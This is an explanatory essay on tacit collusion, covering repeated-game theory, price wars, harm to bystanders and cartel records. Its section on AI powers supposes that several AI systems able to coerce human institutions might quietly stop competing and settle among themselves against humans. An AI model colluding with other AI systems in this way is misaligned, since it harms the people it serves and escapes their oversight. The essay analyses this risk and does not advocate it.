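# Tacit collusion: when rivals stop competing and outsiders lose their protection

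## How competition protects outsiders, and how collusion removes the protection

Economists call it tacit collusion when rival sellers keep their prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, and to retaliate with price cuts if it undercuts them. The term comes from the study of markets with few sellers, and most of the evidence concerns prices, but the worry applies more widely. When several powerful parties compete over weaker people, the competition gives those people protection they did not have to fight for, but only while the parties keep competing.

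### Two shops on a street

*Markets with a Small Number of Sellers*, a chapter of an open economics textbook, describes two gas stations that face each other across a street and both start at $2 a gallon. If fuel costs each station $1.50 a gallon and drivers on the street buy 1,000 gallons a day, each station sells 500 gallons at $2 and makes a $250 profit. Drivers can read both signs and buy wherever the price is lower, so if one owner drops to $1.99, that station sells all 1,000 gallons and makes $490. The other station now sells nothing, so its owner cuts the price to $1.98, which would bring a $480 profit. The cuts stop at $1.50, because below that price the stations would lose money on every gallon.

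Each owner wanted the drivers' money and could get it only by charging them less, so the drivers benefited even though neither owner meant to do them a favor. A driver in this position does not have to bargain, organize, or even know what fuel costs, as long as a second seller wants the business and the driver can cross the street to buy from it.

Both owners would have done better by staying at $2. The textbook chapter makes the point with a simplified game in which each station can charge only a high price or a low one. Costs work a little differently in this version, so the stations still earn something at the low price. Station A's profits are these:

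| | Station B charges the high price | Station B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Station A charges the high price | $100 | $0 |
| Station A charges the low price | $120 | $60 |

If B charges the high price, A earns $120 by charging the low price and $100 by matching B. If B charges the low price, A earns $60 by matching it and nothing by charging the high price. A therefore earns more by charging the low price whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both charge the low price and earn $60 each, although they would earn $100 each if both charged the high price. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and drivers on the street pay less because of it.

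But the table describes a single round. Real stations set prices every day and can see each other's signs, so an owner who expects a cut today to bring a matching cut tomorrow may decide that one day of extra sales is not worth it. Both prices can then stay at $2 without the owners ever discussing them. Drivers can still choose between the two stations, but the choice no longer gets them a lower price.

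### What counts as a high price

To tell whether rivals are holding back, we need to know what they would charge if they competed. The usual competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, the set of prices at which no firm gains by changing only its own price. For the two gas stations, it is $1.50. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, use the same benchmark when they describe tacit collusion as producing outcomes above those of one-round play. The joint-monopoly price, at the other end, maximizes the rivals' combined profit and is what a single owner of both stations would charge. Even that price is limited, because drivers start to stay home if gas gets too expensive. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive benchmark, whatever the cause.

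The benchmark is often higher than cost. A gas station that can pump only 25,000 gallons a month and already sells all of it gains nothing by undercutting its neighbor, because it has no fuel left for the neighbor's customers. Two pizza restaurants on one street can also each keep some margin, because some people prefer one kitchen to the other. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) distinguish this sort of market power from tacit collusion in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, because it arises when each firm does its best against the others. A high margin is therefore weak evidence of collusion. Even a price above the benchmark may come from a seller who has misjudged demand.

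The benchmark is also hard to find in real markets, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993) illustrates. The cigarette maker Liggett, which had pioneered cheap generic cigarettes, accused its rival Brown & Williamson of selling generics below cost to press Liggett into raising its prices. The alleged aim was to keep branded cigarette prices high across the industry. List prices rose twice a year from 1986 to 1989, and Liggett's expert testified that they rose faster than costs. The Court was not persuaded, because coupons and rebates meant that smokers paid less than the list price. Generics had also grown from 4% to more than 15% of the market in the five years after the alleged scheme began, whereas sellers who hold prices up normally sell less.

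### Tacit and explicit collusion

In explicit collusion, firms reach the same high prices by communicating and agreeing on them. A group of firms that does this is a cartel, so if the two station owners telephone each other and settle on $2, they have formed one, and in most countries they have broken the law. Green and colleagues treat a pair of gas stations as the textbook case of coordination without communication, but they also cite investigations in which Canada's Competition Bureau found gas retailers phoning one another to agree on prices and when to raise them. Drivers could not have told from the posted prices whether the retailers had talked.

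Firms can collude tacitly without communicating. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, describes a station that raises its price well above the competitive level and a neighbor that matches it. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal. Harrington also describes a gray area, concerted action, in which firms communicate but never expressly agree. For example, one firm publicly announces a pricing policy and its rivals adopt it without replying. Harrington counts this as tacit collusion too, but a stricter usage, which allows no communication at all, excludes it.

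Economists and lawyers draw the line between tacit and explicit collusion in different places. Green and colleagues distinguish starting a collusive scheme from running it, and consider firms that talk once to set up the scheme and then run it without talking. Economists would call this explicit collusion, while lawyers, on Green and colleagues' reading, would probably call it a tacit agreement. The difference matters when interpreting evidence, because firms that appear not to have communicated for years may still be following a scheme they set up in one early conversation.

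The driver pays $2 whether or not the firms talk to each other, but according to Harrington, antitrust law targets the process by which firms reach an understanding, not the outcome. The U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which firms may in effect share monopoly power. Authorities elsewhere take much the same view. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), parallel behavior without any agreement or contact between competitors generally breaks no antitrust law. European firms, for instance, may adapt to what they expect their competitors to do, as long as each decides its own policy independently. The law therefore protects customers against cartels but mostly not against tacit collusion.

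### Customers and bystanders

So far the outsiders have all been buyers, but "third party" can mean anyone outside the group of rivals whom the rivals' conduct affects. A third party who has something the rivals want, such as money, labor, or a vote, is a customer, and one who doesn't is a bystander. The drivers on the street are customers of the two gas stations. A neighbor who has no car but breathes the exhaust from the traffic that cheap fuel brings is a bystander, and neither station will cut its price to win that neighbor over.

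Competition is not designed to protect bystanders, and it can make things worse for them. A factory owner who saves money by dumping waste in the river can undercut a rival who pays to treat it, and the rival must then lose sales or start dumping too. Rivals can also please their customers at a bystander's expense. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) measured this among the private garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so the garages cannot compete on price, but they can compete on leniency. They have reason to, because owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year and may take their repair business with them.

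Across 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010, each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood raised the figure to 0.09. Because 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that an extra rival lets through roughly one in every hundred cars that should fail. To check whether garages in dense areas were just learning tricks from each other, Bennett and colleagues looked at facilities that test only their own company's or city's fleet and so have no customers to lose. Those facilities did not become more lenient when rivals were near. The drivers got what they wanted, and the people who breathe the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides had nothing to offer the garages. Something similar may hold among carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's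 Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models in which fiercer competition leads to more cheating on emissions.

Restraint among rivals, which costs customers money, can therefore be good for bystanders. Oil is the biggest example, though the restraint there is explicit, since the governments in OPEC (the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries) meet to discuss how much to produce. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, by Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, compares the actual history of oil with an estimate of what a competitive market would have done. OPEC's restraint made oil more expensive, so people burned less of it. It also shifted some production to countries with dirtier oil (0.63 tons of CO2 per barrel in the United States, against about 0.54 in Saudi Arabia), but this effect was much smaller. NBER's summary of the study, *The Environmental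 Benefits of OPEC’s Collusive Behavior* (2025), puts the net reduction at 67.7 billion tons of CO2 between 1970 and 2021, or about $4 trillion of avoided damage at $60 a ton.

*Emperor Has No Clothes*, a study of OPEC's place in the oil market, argues that OPEC does not operate as a cartel and that Saudi Arabia probably has some market power on its own. If so, the example is partly about a single large seller limiting its output. In either case, people who suffer from a warmer climate gain from the unburned oil.

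Restraint does not always help bystanders, however. From 2009 to 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated on the exhaust cleaning of their diesel cars, including the size of the tanks for AdBlue, the fluid the cleaning system uses. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports fines of €875 million and quotes the EU's antitrust chief, Margrethe Vestager, who said the companies had the technology to go beyond the legal emission standards and colluded to limit its use. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) objects that the conduct was by its nature capable of restricting competition on cleaning beyond the legal minimum, which is a weaker claim than that the cars would otherwise have been cleaner. The effect on bystanders depends on what the rivals stop competing over. Restraint spares bystanders some harm if the rivals would have competed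 by selling more oil or passing dirty cars, but it takes a benefit away if they would have competed by making cleaner engines.

### The question about AI powers

Similar questions arise about AI. An AI power here means an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, with enough independent capability to bargain with human institutions or coerce them. Suppose that several exist and want different things. Some people expect them to keep one another in check and compete for human support, much as the two stations compete for drivers. Others expect them to settle with one another in ways that harm humans. The hopeful view is right only if humans hold something the AI powers want and the AI powers keep competing with each other for it. If they stop competing for it, humans are like the driver who faces two signs at $2. If humans have nothing to offer, even fierce competition among AI powers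 would not protect them and might well harm them.

Nobody has observed such a contest, so the evidence has to come from smaller ones. Theory can show whether and under which conditions self-interested rivals can hold back from competing without an agreement, but not how often they will. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that it is also little help in predicting whether a particular industry will collude. The record of human firms and employers involves real money, but an outsider can rarely be sure that none of them communicated. In a laboratory, the experimenter can forbid all communication and calculate the competitive benchmark exactly, but the players usually play for small sums over an hour or two.

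Simulations with learning algorithms involve no human players, so they can show whether programs that only pursue profit arrive at high prices by themselves. The experimenter can also force one program to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates, which is the best available way to tell collusion from a failure to learn. Experiments with language models test systems more like a future AI power, but still in artificial markets. To find out whether this happens to paying customers, researchers need field data on pricing software, where they have to estimate the competitive benchmark. The OECD describes tacit collusion among self-learning algorithms as a "hypothetical risk" and reports that many authorities find it hard to judge for lack of cases. Attempted remedies provide evidence on whether anyone can get rivals to compete again once they have stopped. Since an AI power might court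 people with things other than low prices, evidence on how today's AI systems and AI companies treat the people they compete over is also relevant.

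## The theory of holding prices up without an agreement

The two gas stations cut their prices to cost because each owner was thinking about a single day. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model. Sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. When sellers compete this way only once, two are enough to bring the price down to cost, and adding more doesn't lower it further. The price can stay higher if they compete every day.

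### An unspoken threat

For simplicity, suppose drivers will pay up to $2 a gallon and buy nothing above that. Then $2 is the joint-monopoly price, at which the two stations together make $500 a day. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gave the standard account of how they can stay there. Each station charges $2 on the first day and keeps doing so as long as the other does. If either ever charges less, both charge $1.50 from the next day on, forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger, the price cut the deviation, and the return to $1.50 the punishment.

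A threat only deters if the other side believes it. This one is reasonable to believe because $1.50 is the Nash equilibrium of a single day. An owner who expects the neighboring station to charge $1.50 every day can do no better than charge $1.50 too, so neither owner has a reason to stop the punishment alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate Friedman's result for repeated games in general. If an outcome gives every player more than the one-round equilibrium does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

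Economists measure patience with the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1. A dollar of profit in the next round counts as δ dollars now, so at an interest rate of R per round, δ is 1/(1 + R). δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), for instance, each round has a 95% chance of leading to another, which serves as a δ of 0.95.

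Now let n identical sellers share a total profit of π in each round at the collusive price. A seller that keeps to the price earns π/n every time, and the whole stream is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes the whole market once, earns almost exactly π, and earns nothing afterward. Keeping to the price is at least as good if π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which rearranges to

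δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. It rises with the number of sellers because each has a smaller share of the market, so each gains more by taking the rest and loses less when the high price collapses.

The formula no longer contains the profit π, so in this market $2 is no harder to sustain than $1.60. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this all-or-nothing result holds only in the simplest case. In other markets, moderately patient sellers can sustain a price somewhat above the competitive one but not the monopoly price.

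Rivals may also take time to notice a cut or to answer it. If they need k rounds, the undercutter enjoys the whole market for k rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

When δ is 0.95, two sellers can tolerate a lag of 13 rounds, four sellers a lag of five, and ten sellers a lag of two.

Competition does not always drive profits to zero, and an undercutter does not always win every customer. The general condition therefore compares three profits for a single seller: what it earns by deviating while the others hold their price (π_D), what it earns under collusion (π_C), and what it earns in the competitive equilibrium (π_N). Keeping to the price pays if π_C/(1 − δ) is at least π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ), or

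δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

The top of the fraction is the gain from one round of cheating, and the bottom is the difference in profit between a round of cheating and a round of punishment. With the profits of $120, $100 and $60 from the earlier table of high and low prices, the threshold is 20/60, or one third.

### A worked example with four sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested pricing algorithms in a slightly more realistic market. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes this kind of market as the standard benchmark for research on algorithmic collusion. The products differ a little, so a seller that charges more than its rivals loses many of its customers but not all of them. If seller i charges p_i, its share of the potential customers is

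q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / [Σ_j e^((a − p_j)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)].

Economists call this logit demand. Each product has quality a, and a₀ is the value of the outside option, buying nothing. μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. The smaller it is, the more readily they switch to save money. The usual settings are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, runs the market with four sellers and calculates the benchmark prices and profits. The consumer surplus figures below follow from the same demand formula.

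| Four sellers | Competitive benchmark | Joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| Consumer surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |

The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that even the competitive price is well above the cost of 1, because the products differ.

Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and one considers a cut. Its most profitable price is about 1.60, which would bring it 59% of the customers and a profit of about 0.355, while the profit of each of the other three would fall from 0.20 to about 0.10. The threshold is (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn at most about 0.41, compared with 0.34 from colluding and 0.22 from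 competing, so the threshold is about 0.39.

Both thresholds are lower than the 0.75 and 0.5 for identical products, because a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.60 gives up a lot on each sale and still leaves many customers with its rivals. Sellers go on earning 0.08 each after collusion breaks down, and this milder punishment makes collusion harder to sustain, but with these settings the first effect outweighs the second. The second could matter more in other markets, and Ivaldi and colleagues regard the overall effect of this kind of product variety as ambiguous.

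Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. It equals μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula. When the price rises from 1.33 to 2.05, buyers lose 0.66 per potential customer, while the four sellers together gain about 0.48. The remaining 0.18 is lost to everyone because some buyers who would have paid more than the product costs to make no longer buy it.

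Experimenters use these benchmarks to calculate a collusion index, Δ, the share of the gap between competitive and joint-monopoly profit that the sellers capture. An average profit of 0.14 in the four-seller market gives a Δ of about 0.5. The index can be misleading at high prices, because sellers who price far above 2.05 lose so many customers that their profits fall, which lowers Δ.

### What makes collusion easier or harder

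Ivaldi and colleagues wrote their report to help competition authorities decide which markets to worry about. They start with two identical sellers, whose threshold is 0.5, then change one feature of the market and recalculate the threshold. Any change that raises it makes collusion harder.

| Change to the two-seller market | δ must be at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In each later round, an entrant wipes out the profit with probability e | 1/(2 − e) | e = 0.3: 0.59 |
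| In each later round, an innovation drives one seller out with probability r | 1/(2(1 − r)) | r = 0.2: 0.63 |
| Demand grows by a fraction g each round | 1/(2(1 + g)) | 10% growth: 0.45; 10% decline: 0.56 |
| Demand swings up or down at random by a fraction s | (1 + s)/(2 + s) | s = 0.5: 0.60 |
| One seller has a lower cost; γ is twice the cost gap divided by that seller's margin | 1/(2 − γ) | costs of $1.50 and $1.60, price of $2: 0.63 |
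| One seller has a larger capacity, K, than the other, k | K/(K + k) | twice the capacity: 0.67 |

The number of rivals also matters for a reason that 1 − 1/n does not capture. Sellers who cannot talk must still arrive at the same price, and a larger group probably finds that harder, although Ivaldi and colleagues found little economic literature on the point. Laboratory experiments can test it directly. The European Commission appears to share the view. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, used past merger decisions to infer when the Commission expects tacit collusion. They found that it rarely does, and then mostly in markets with two sellers of similar size. This is evidence of what the Commission believes, and the belief may itself come from the theory.

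Frequent interaction helps collusion because punishment comes sooner. Gas stations that change their prices daily can answer a cut the next day, but a manufacturer that sells under annual contracts has to wait a year. Large customers can exploit this by buying in bulk, which makes each contract more tempting to win and delays the next chance to retaliate. The U.S. government has bought vaccines this way to break up collusion among suppliers. An unexpected large order also makes undercutting more tempting. With δ at 0.95, two sellers will hold their price through a single order worth up to 19 ordinary rounds of business, but four sellers will do so only if the order is worth no more than about six. Large buyers can also refuse to pay a high price, as they could with a monopolist, which leaves the sellers less to gain from colluding.

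Entry weakens collusion because high prices attract newcomers, who undercut them. It also makes the threat of a price war less effective, since a seller who expects newcomers to destroy the market's profits next year has little to lose by starting a war this year. Innovation has a similar effect, since a firm that may soon have or face a far better product cares less about its old rivals' future prices. Growth has the opposite effect, because it makes tomorrow's shared profit larger than what a seller can gain by undercutting today. Ivaldi and colleagues note that courts and the Commission have still often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion. Both views can be right, because growing markets also tend to attract entrants.

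Differences between sellers make collusion harder to sustain. If one gas station buys fuel at $1.50 and its neighbor at $1.60, the station with lower costs earns more on every customer it takes from the other. It also has less to fear from a price war, because it can still earn ten cents a gallon at a price where its neighbor earns nothing. If demand responds to price, the two will also prefer different collusive prices. They can lower the threshold from 0.63 to 0.56 by letting the lower-cost station serve more of the drivers, but then the other station becomes more tempted to cut its price. A seller with more capacity than its rivals is also hard to discipline, because it can take more business from them and they can take less back.

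An impatient seller poses the same problem. Suppose two patient sellers have a δ of 0.7 and a third cares less about the future. Each patient seller will keep its price high for as little as 30% of the market, which leaves 40% for the third. That share is enough to stop the third from undercutting them only if its own δ is at least 0.6. Competition lawyers use the term "maverick" for a firm that will not go along with the high price. A firm that is a maverick because of a temporary cost advantage will stop being one when the advantage ends, but a firm that is one because it uses a different technology may remain a maverick.

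Firms that meet in several markets can use a market where collusion is easy to sustain it in one where it is hard. Suppose two sellers have one town to themselves and share a second, equally profitable town with a third seller. Their δ is 0.62, below the 0.67 that three equal sellers would need in the second town. The two can still hold the price up there by leaving the third seller 38% of that town, enough that it has no reason to undercut them, and by threatening each other with a price war in both towns if either cuts its price. The example comes from Ivaldi and colleagues, and working it through gives a minimum δ of 0.6 for colluding in both towns. Owning shares in a rival also helps, because a firm that cuts its price then reduces the value of its own investment.

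Some competitive moves are harder to answer than a price cut. If customers want to use whatever software everyone else uses, a seller that wins a large lead may keep it, and later retaliation does little. Large factories create a similar problem, because once a firm has built one, its rivals have to accept it. In a merger case in the paper industry, the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn showed that firms cannot collude over capacity if demand is constant and plants never wear out. If demand grows or plants wear out, firms have to keep building, so a rival can hold back or retaliate in the next round of investment.

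Davies and Olczak, in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, warn against using the same checklist for every kind of collusion. The repeated game fits tacit collusion more easily than it fits cartels, because cartel members can talk through some of the difficulties.

### Secret price cuts

The patience requirement alone rules out few cases of tacit collusion. A station owner who borrows at 10% a year and resets the price daily has a δ of about 0.9997, and by the basic formula more than 3,000 such stations could keep the price at $2. Nobody expects that to happen, so some other obstacle must usually prevent it.

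Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that the obstacle is detecting secret discounts. The station owners can read each other's signs, but many sellers negotiate prices in private. A steel mill can publish a high price and secretly offer a few customers a discount. Rivals cannot retaliate against a discount they have not discovered. Stigler was thinking of firms that had already agreed on a price, but firms that have never spoken to each other face the same difficulty.

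If a rival has probability p of learning about each discount, the chance that it learns about at least one of n discounts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if p is only 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 customers and 99.996% for 1,000. A seller therefore cannot keep discounts to thousands of buyers secret, but it can make a private deal with one big chain. Stigler concluded that collusion often works against small buyers even where it fails against large ones. Small retailers might pay the collusive price for years while a nearby chain gets a discount.

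Stigler also expected collusion to work better against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every losing bidder learns who undercut it and by how much. In the vaccine example, the government was instead the buyer that broke collusion up. Both effects can operate at once, because a government's large orders give sellers a reason to cheat even when public bids make cheating easier to detect. In building construction, by contrast, every large job may have a new client, so firms have no regular customers whose departure would reveal a rival's price cut.

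Where customers do come back, sellers can look for cheating in their own sales figures. Some customers leave every year by chance, so a rival can win a few more before the losses look suspicious. Stigler calculated how many for markets of different sizes, treating losses as suspicious once they exceeded normal chance by a set amount. With two sellers, and buyers who have a 95% chance of returning to their usual supplier, a secret price cutter can gain 6.9% in sales undetected if there are 20 buyers, but only 1.5% if there are 400. If the buyers are less loyal and return only 80% of the time, the figure for 20 buyers rises to 12.6%. A price cutter can also gain more when there are more sellers. In a market of 200 loyal buyers, one of two sellers can gain 2.2%, whereas one of ten can take 2.8% from each of nine rivals, or about 25% altogether.

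Larger numbers make detection easier because luck averages out. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to testing whether a die is unfair. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would give about 15, could just be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 almost certainly isn't.

What buyers can see has a less regular effect on collusion than what rival sellers can see. *Sustainability of collusion and market transparency in a sequential search market* (De Tullio and Puleio, 2021) studies a market in which some buyers know every price and others have to search. As the share of informed buyers rises, the threshold for full collusion first falls and then rises again. A larger share gives an undercutter more customers to win, but it also makes the price war afterward more severe. Publishing prices can therefore help or hurt collusion, even before considering that competitors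 will see them too.

### Price wars that nobody caused

In Stigler's setting, as Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out, prices are secret and sales are visible. Most later work reverses this, and its founding paper is *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). In that paper's model, firms sell an identical product and secretly choose how much to produce. Everyone sees the market price, but it also depends on demand, which nobody observes directly. A low price could mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand was weak.

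The firms deal with this by using a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm limits its output. When the price falls below it, all of them produce at the one-round competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then limit output again. A firm that considers overproducing must weigh the extra sales against a higher chance of setting off a price war. If the firms have chosen the trigger and the length of the wars well, overproducing is not worth the risk.

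Price wars happen in this equilibrium even though no firm cheats and every firm can work out that a low price is due to weak demand. The firms still have to fight, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would become profitable and the restraint would end. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly price reports in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week. If each war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one a year. These numbers are close to those that Porter estimated for American railroads in the 1880s.

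Poor information thus makes collusion less profitable and may make it impossible. Ivaldi and colleagues use a simpler version, due to Tirole, in which two sellers see only their own sales and all customers disappear with some probability in each round. If δ is 0.9 and customers disappear in one round out of ten, a price war has to last two rounds to deter cheating. If they disappear in three rounds out of ten, it has to last four. If they disappear in more than half of all rounds, no price war is long enough, however patient the sellers are.

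Observers had usually taken price wars as a sign that collusion was breaking down, and some had argued that authorities could leave such markets alone. In Green and Porter's model, price wars help keep collusion going. Customers get low prices for ten weeks and then pay high prices for most of the year. Green and Porter thought it logically possible for firms to fall into such a scheme tacitly, without talking, but they found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because the scheme's details are complicated.

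### Why booms are dangerous

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) changed the assumption about demand by letting firms see how strong it is before they set their prices. A boom makes undercutting more tempting because there are more customers to take now, while the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to normal.

Suppose that the two gas stations sell 500 gallons a day between them on quiet days and 1,500 on busy ones, that both kinds of day are equally likely, and that the owners are impatient, with a δ of 0.55. At $2, a station earns $125 on a quiet day and $375 on a busy one. Undercutting on a busy day would gain it another $375 but lose it future profits from colluding worth only about $306, so $2 cannot last on busy days. The stations can still collude if they lower the busy-day price to about $1.76. Undercutting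 then gains only $195, slightly less than the $196 or so of future profit it would cost. The price therefore falls on busy days even though neither station is punishing the other.

Green and Porter's model predicts the opposite, that prices collapse when demand is weak. The models differ over whether firms can observe demand. Firms have to treat a bad week as possible cheating only if they cannot. Proponents of both models cite the American railroads of the 1880s. An earlier version of the boom paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), notes that the railroads' price wars occurred when demand was high. It also finds, to Rotemberg and Saloner's surprise, that cement prices tended to fall in booms, although another economist had singled out cement as an industry whose cartel broke up in recessions. If the same price wars can support both models,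 an outside observer who sees only a drop in prices can learn little about its cause.

### Too many possible outcomes

All these models assume that the firms have already settled on a collusive price, and the theory does not explain how they did so. With a δ of 0.9, the two stations can sustain any price from $1.51 to $2, which makes fifty possibilities in whole cents. They also do not have to split the drivers evenly, since a station will go along with any share above 10%. Charging $1.50 every day remains an equilibrium too, however patient the owners are.

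Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew a version of it before anyone claimed it. Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest the others can hold it to when it resists as best it can. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives everyone more than their minimum. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for two players who discount the future and must find every punishment worthwhile to carry out. For larger groups, their proof adds a technical condition that allows players to reward one another for punishing. In the market with four sellers, the sustainable prices include some below the competitive 1.33 as well as some above it. Each seller would accept the low profit from a price below 1.33 because the others threaten something worse.

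If both stations know which day is the last, and each is completely certain that the other is rational, they undercut each other from the start. On the last day, neither has future profits to protect, so both undercut. The day before, both know that the last day is already lost, so they undercut then too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first day. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a long game with a known end can still support cooperation if each player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is irrational in some particular way. By choosing the kind of irrationality, a theorist can get almost any outcome that is possible in a game with no known end.

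Another way to narrow the range is to ask whether players would carry out a punishment that hurts them all. After a price cut, both stations would be better off if they forgave it and returned to $2. But if both expect forgiveness, nothing deters either from cutting its price. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games the prospect of forgiveness strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. It is less clear how far this applies to rivals who never talk, since they may find it as hard to end a price war together as it was to raise the price.

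Many papers avoid the problem by studying the equilibrium that is most profitable for the sellers. Rotemberg and Saloner do this and describe it as one standard technique. It is a sensible way to find out how bad things could get for buyers, but it assumes that the sellers have found the best of their many options without talking and perhaps without knowing each other's costs. If δ is above the threshold, sellers could hold the price at $2, but they could just as well spend years at $1.50, each waiting for the other to raise its price first.

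## The record of human firms and employers

Since theory allows almost any outcome between competition and monopoly, only observation can show how often rivals hold back from competing. Economists know most about cartels, because firms that meet and make agreements leave minutes, letters and sales reports. Some cartels have lasted for decades, while others have collapsed as their members secretly cut prices, which is what Stigler and many economists after him expected cartels to do.

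### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) brought together earlier research on cartels, including some that operated legally. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) added 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990.

| Sample | Cartels | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1920–1939, without those that World War II cut short | 28 | 3.7 years |
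| U.S. Department of Justice cases, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 years |
| International cartels, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 years |
| International cartels with convictions since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years |
| Detailed case studies from 19 industries | 50 | 14 years |

A few very old cartels raise the last figure, and the median in that sample is six years. The median for the 81 recent cartels is seven years. Durations vary widely in every sample. Producers of aluminum phosphide fixed prices from January to November 1990, then stopped because one large producer would not cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

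Cheating ended fewer cartels than Stigler's argument suggests. It ended only three of the 50 cartels in the case studies. New competitors ended just over a third, disputes over how to divide the market ended about a quarter, and wars and legal action ended another quarter. In other samples, which count cheating together with open disagreement, the two account for 24% to 59% of breakups. The vitamin B6 cartel is a typical example of one ended by new competitors. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up the next year.

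Cartels survive cheating partly because their members work hard to check on each other. The citric acid producers, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, exchanged sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy from a member that had sold less than its quota. It made these purchases the following year. American sugar refiners met weekly, and their association let any firm the others accused of cheating defend itself. When the refiners found a violation, they mostly matched it or let it pass. Nobody went back to competitive prices forever, which is the punishment Friedman's grim trigger would require.

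A third of the 81 recent cartels had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against cheaters were more likely to break up. The threat of retaliation may still deter cheating, since a threat that works never has to be carried out, and the cartels that retaliated may have had the most cheating. The bromine cartel suggests that threats do matter. When war stopped its German members from exporting, and so from punishing anyone abroad, Dow Chemical promptly began selling in the regions that the agreement reserved for them.

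Tacit colluders face all these difficulties but can't compare sales figures, hear an accused firm's defense, or renegotiate market shares when a new competitor arrives. If cartels whose members can talk often last less than five years, rivals who can't talk should find it even harder to keep colluding, at least where prices are secret or conditions change quickly.

### How much cartels overcharge

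An overcharge is the percentage by which a cartel raises the price above what buyers would otherwise have paid. Padilla, Andreu and colleagues report in *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* that the 2024 edition of the economist John Connor's study of overcharge estimates covers 709 cartels, more than 60% of them active since 1990. The median overcharge is 25% across the whole study and 21% for 2000 to 2019.

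Researchers who dropped the less reliable estimates or corrected for bias have found lower medians, between 16% and 18%, but even these mean that a typical cartel raises prices by about a sixth. In one of the cleaned datasets, 23% of cartels overcharged by less than 10%, and 7% had no measurable effect on price. Padilla and colleagues, who want courts to take low estimates more seriously, belong to a consultancy whose economists testify in cartel damages cases.

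These percentages compare the cartel's price with the price the firms would have charged without the cartel, not with the competitive price. The firms might have colluded tacitly anyway. If so, buyers were already paying more than the competitive price before the cartel began, and the percentages leave out that excess.

### What the records leave out

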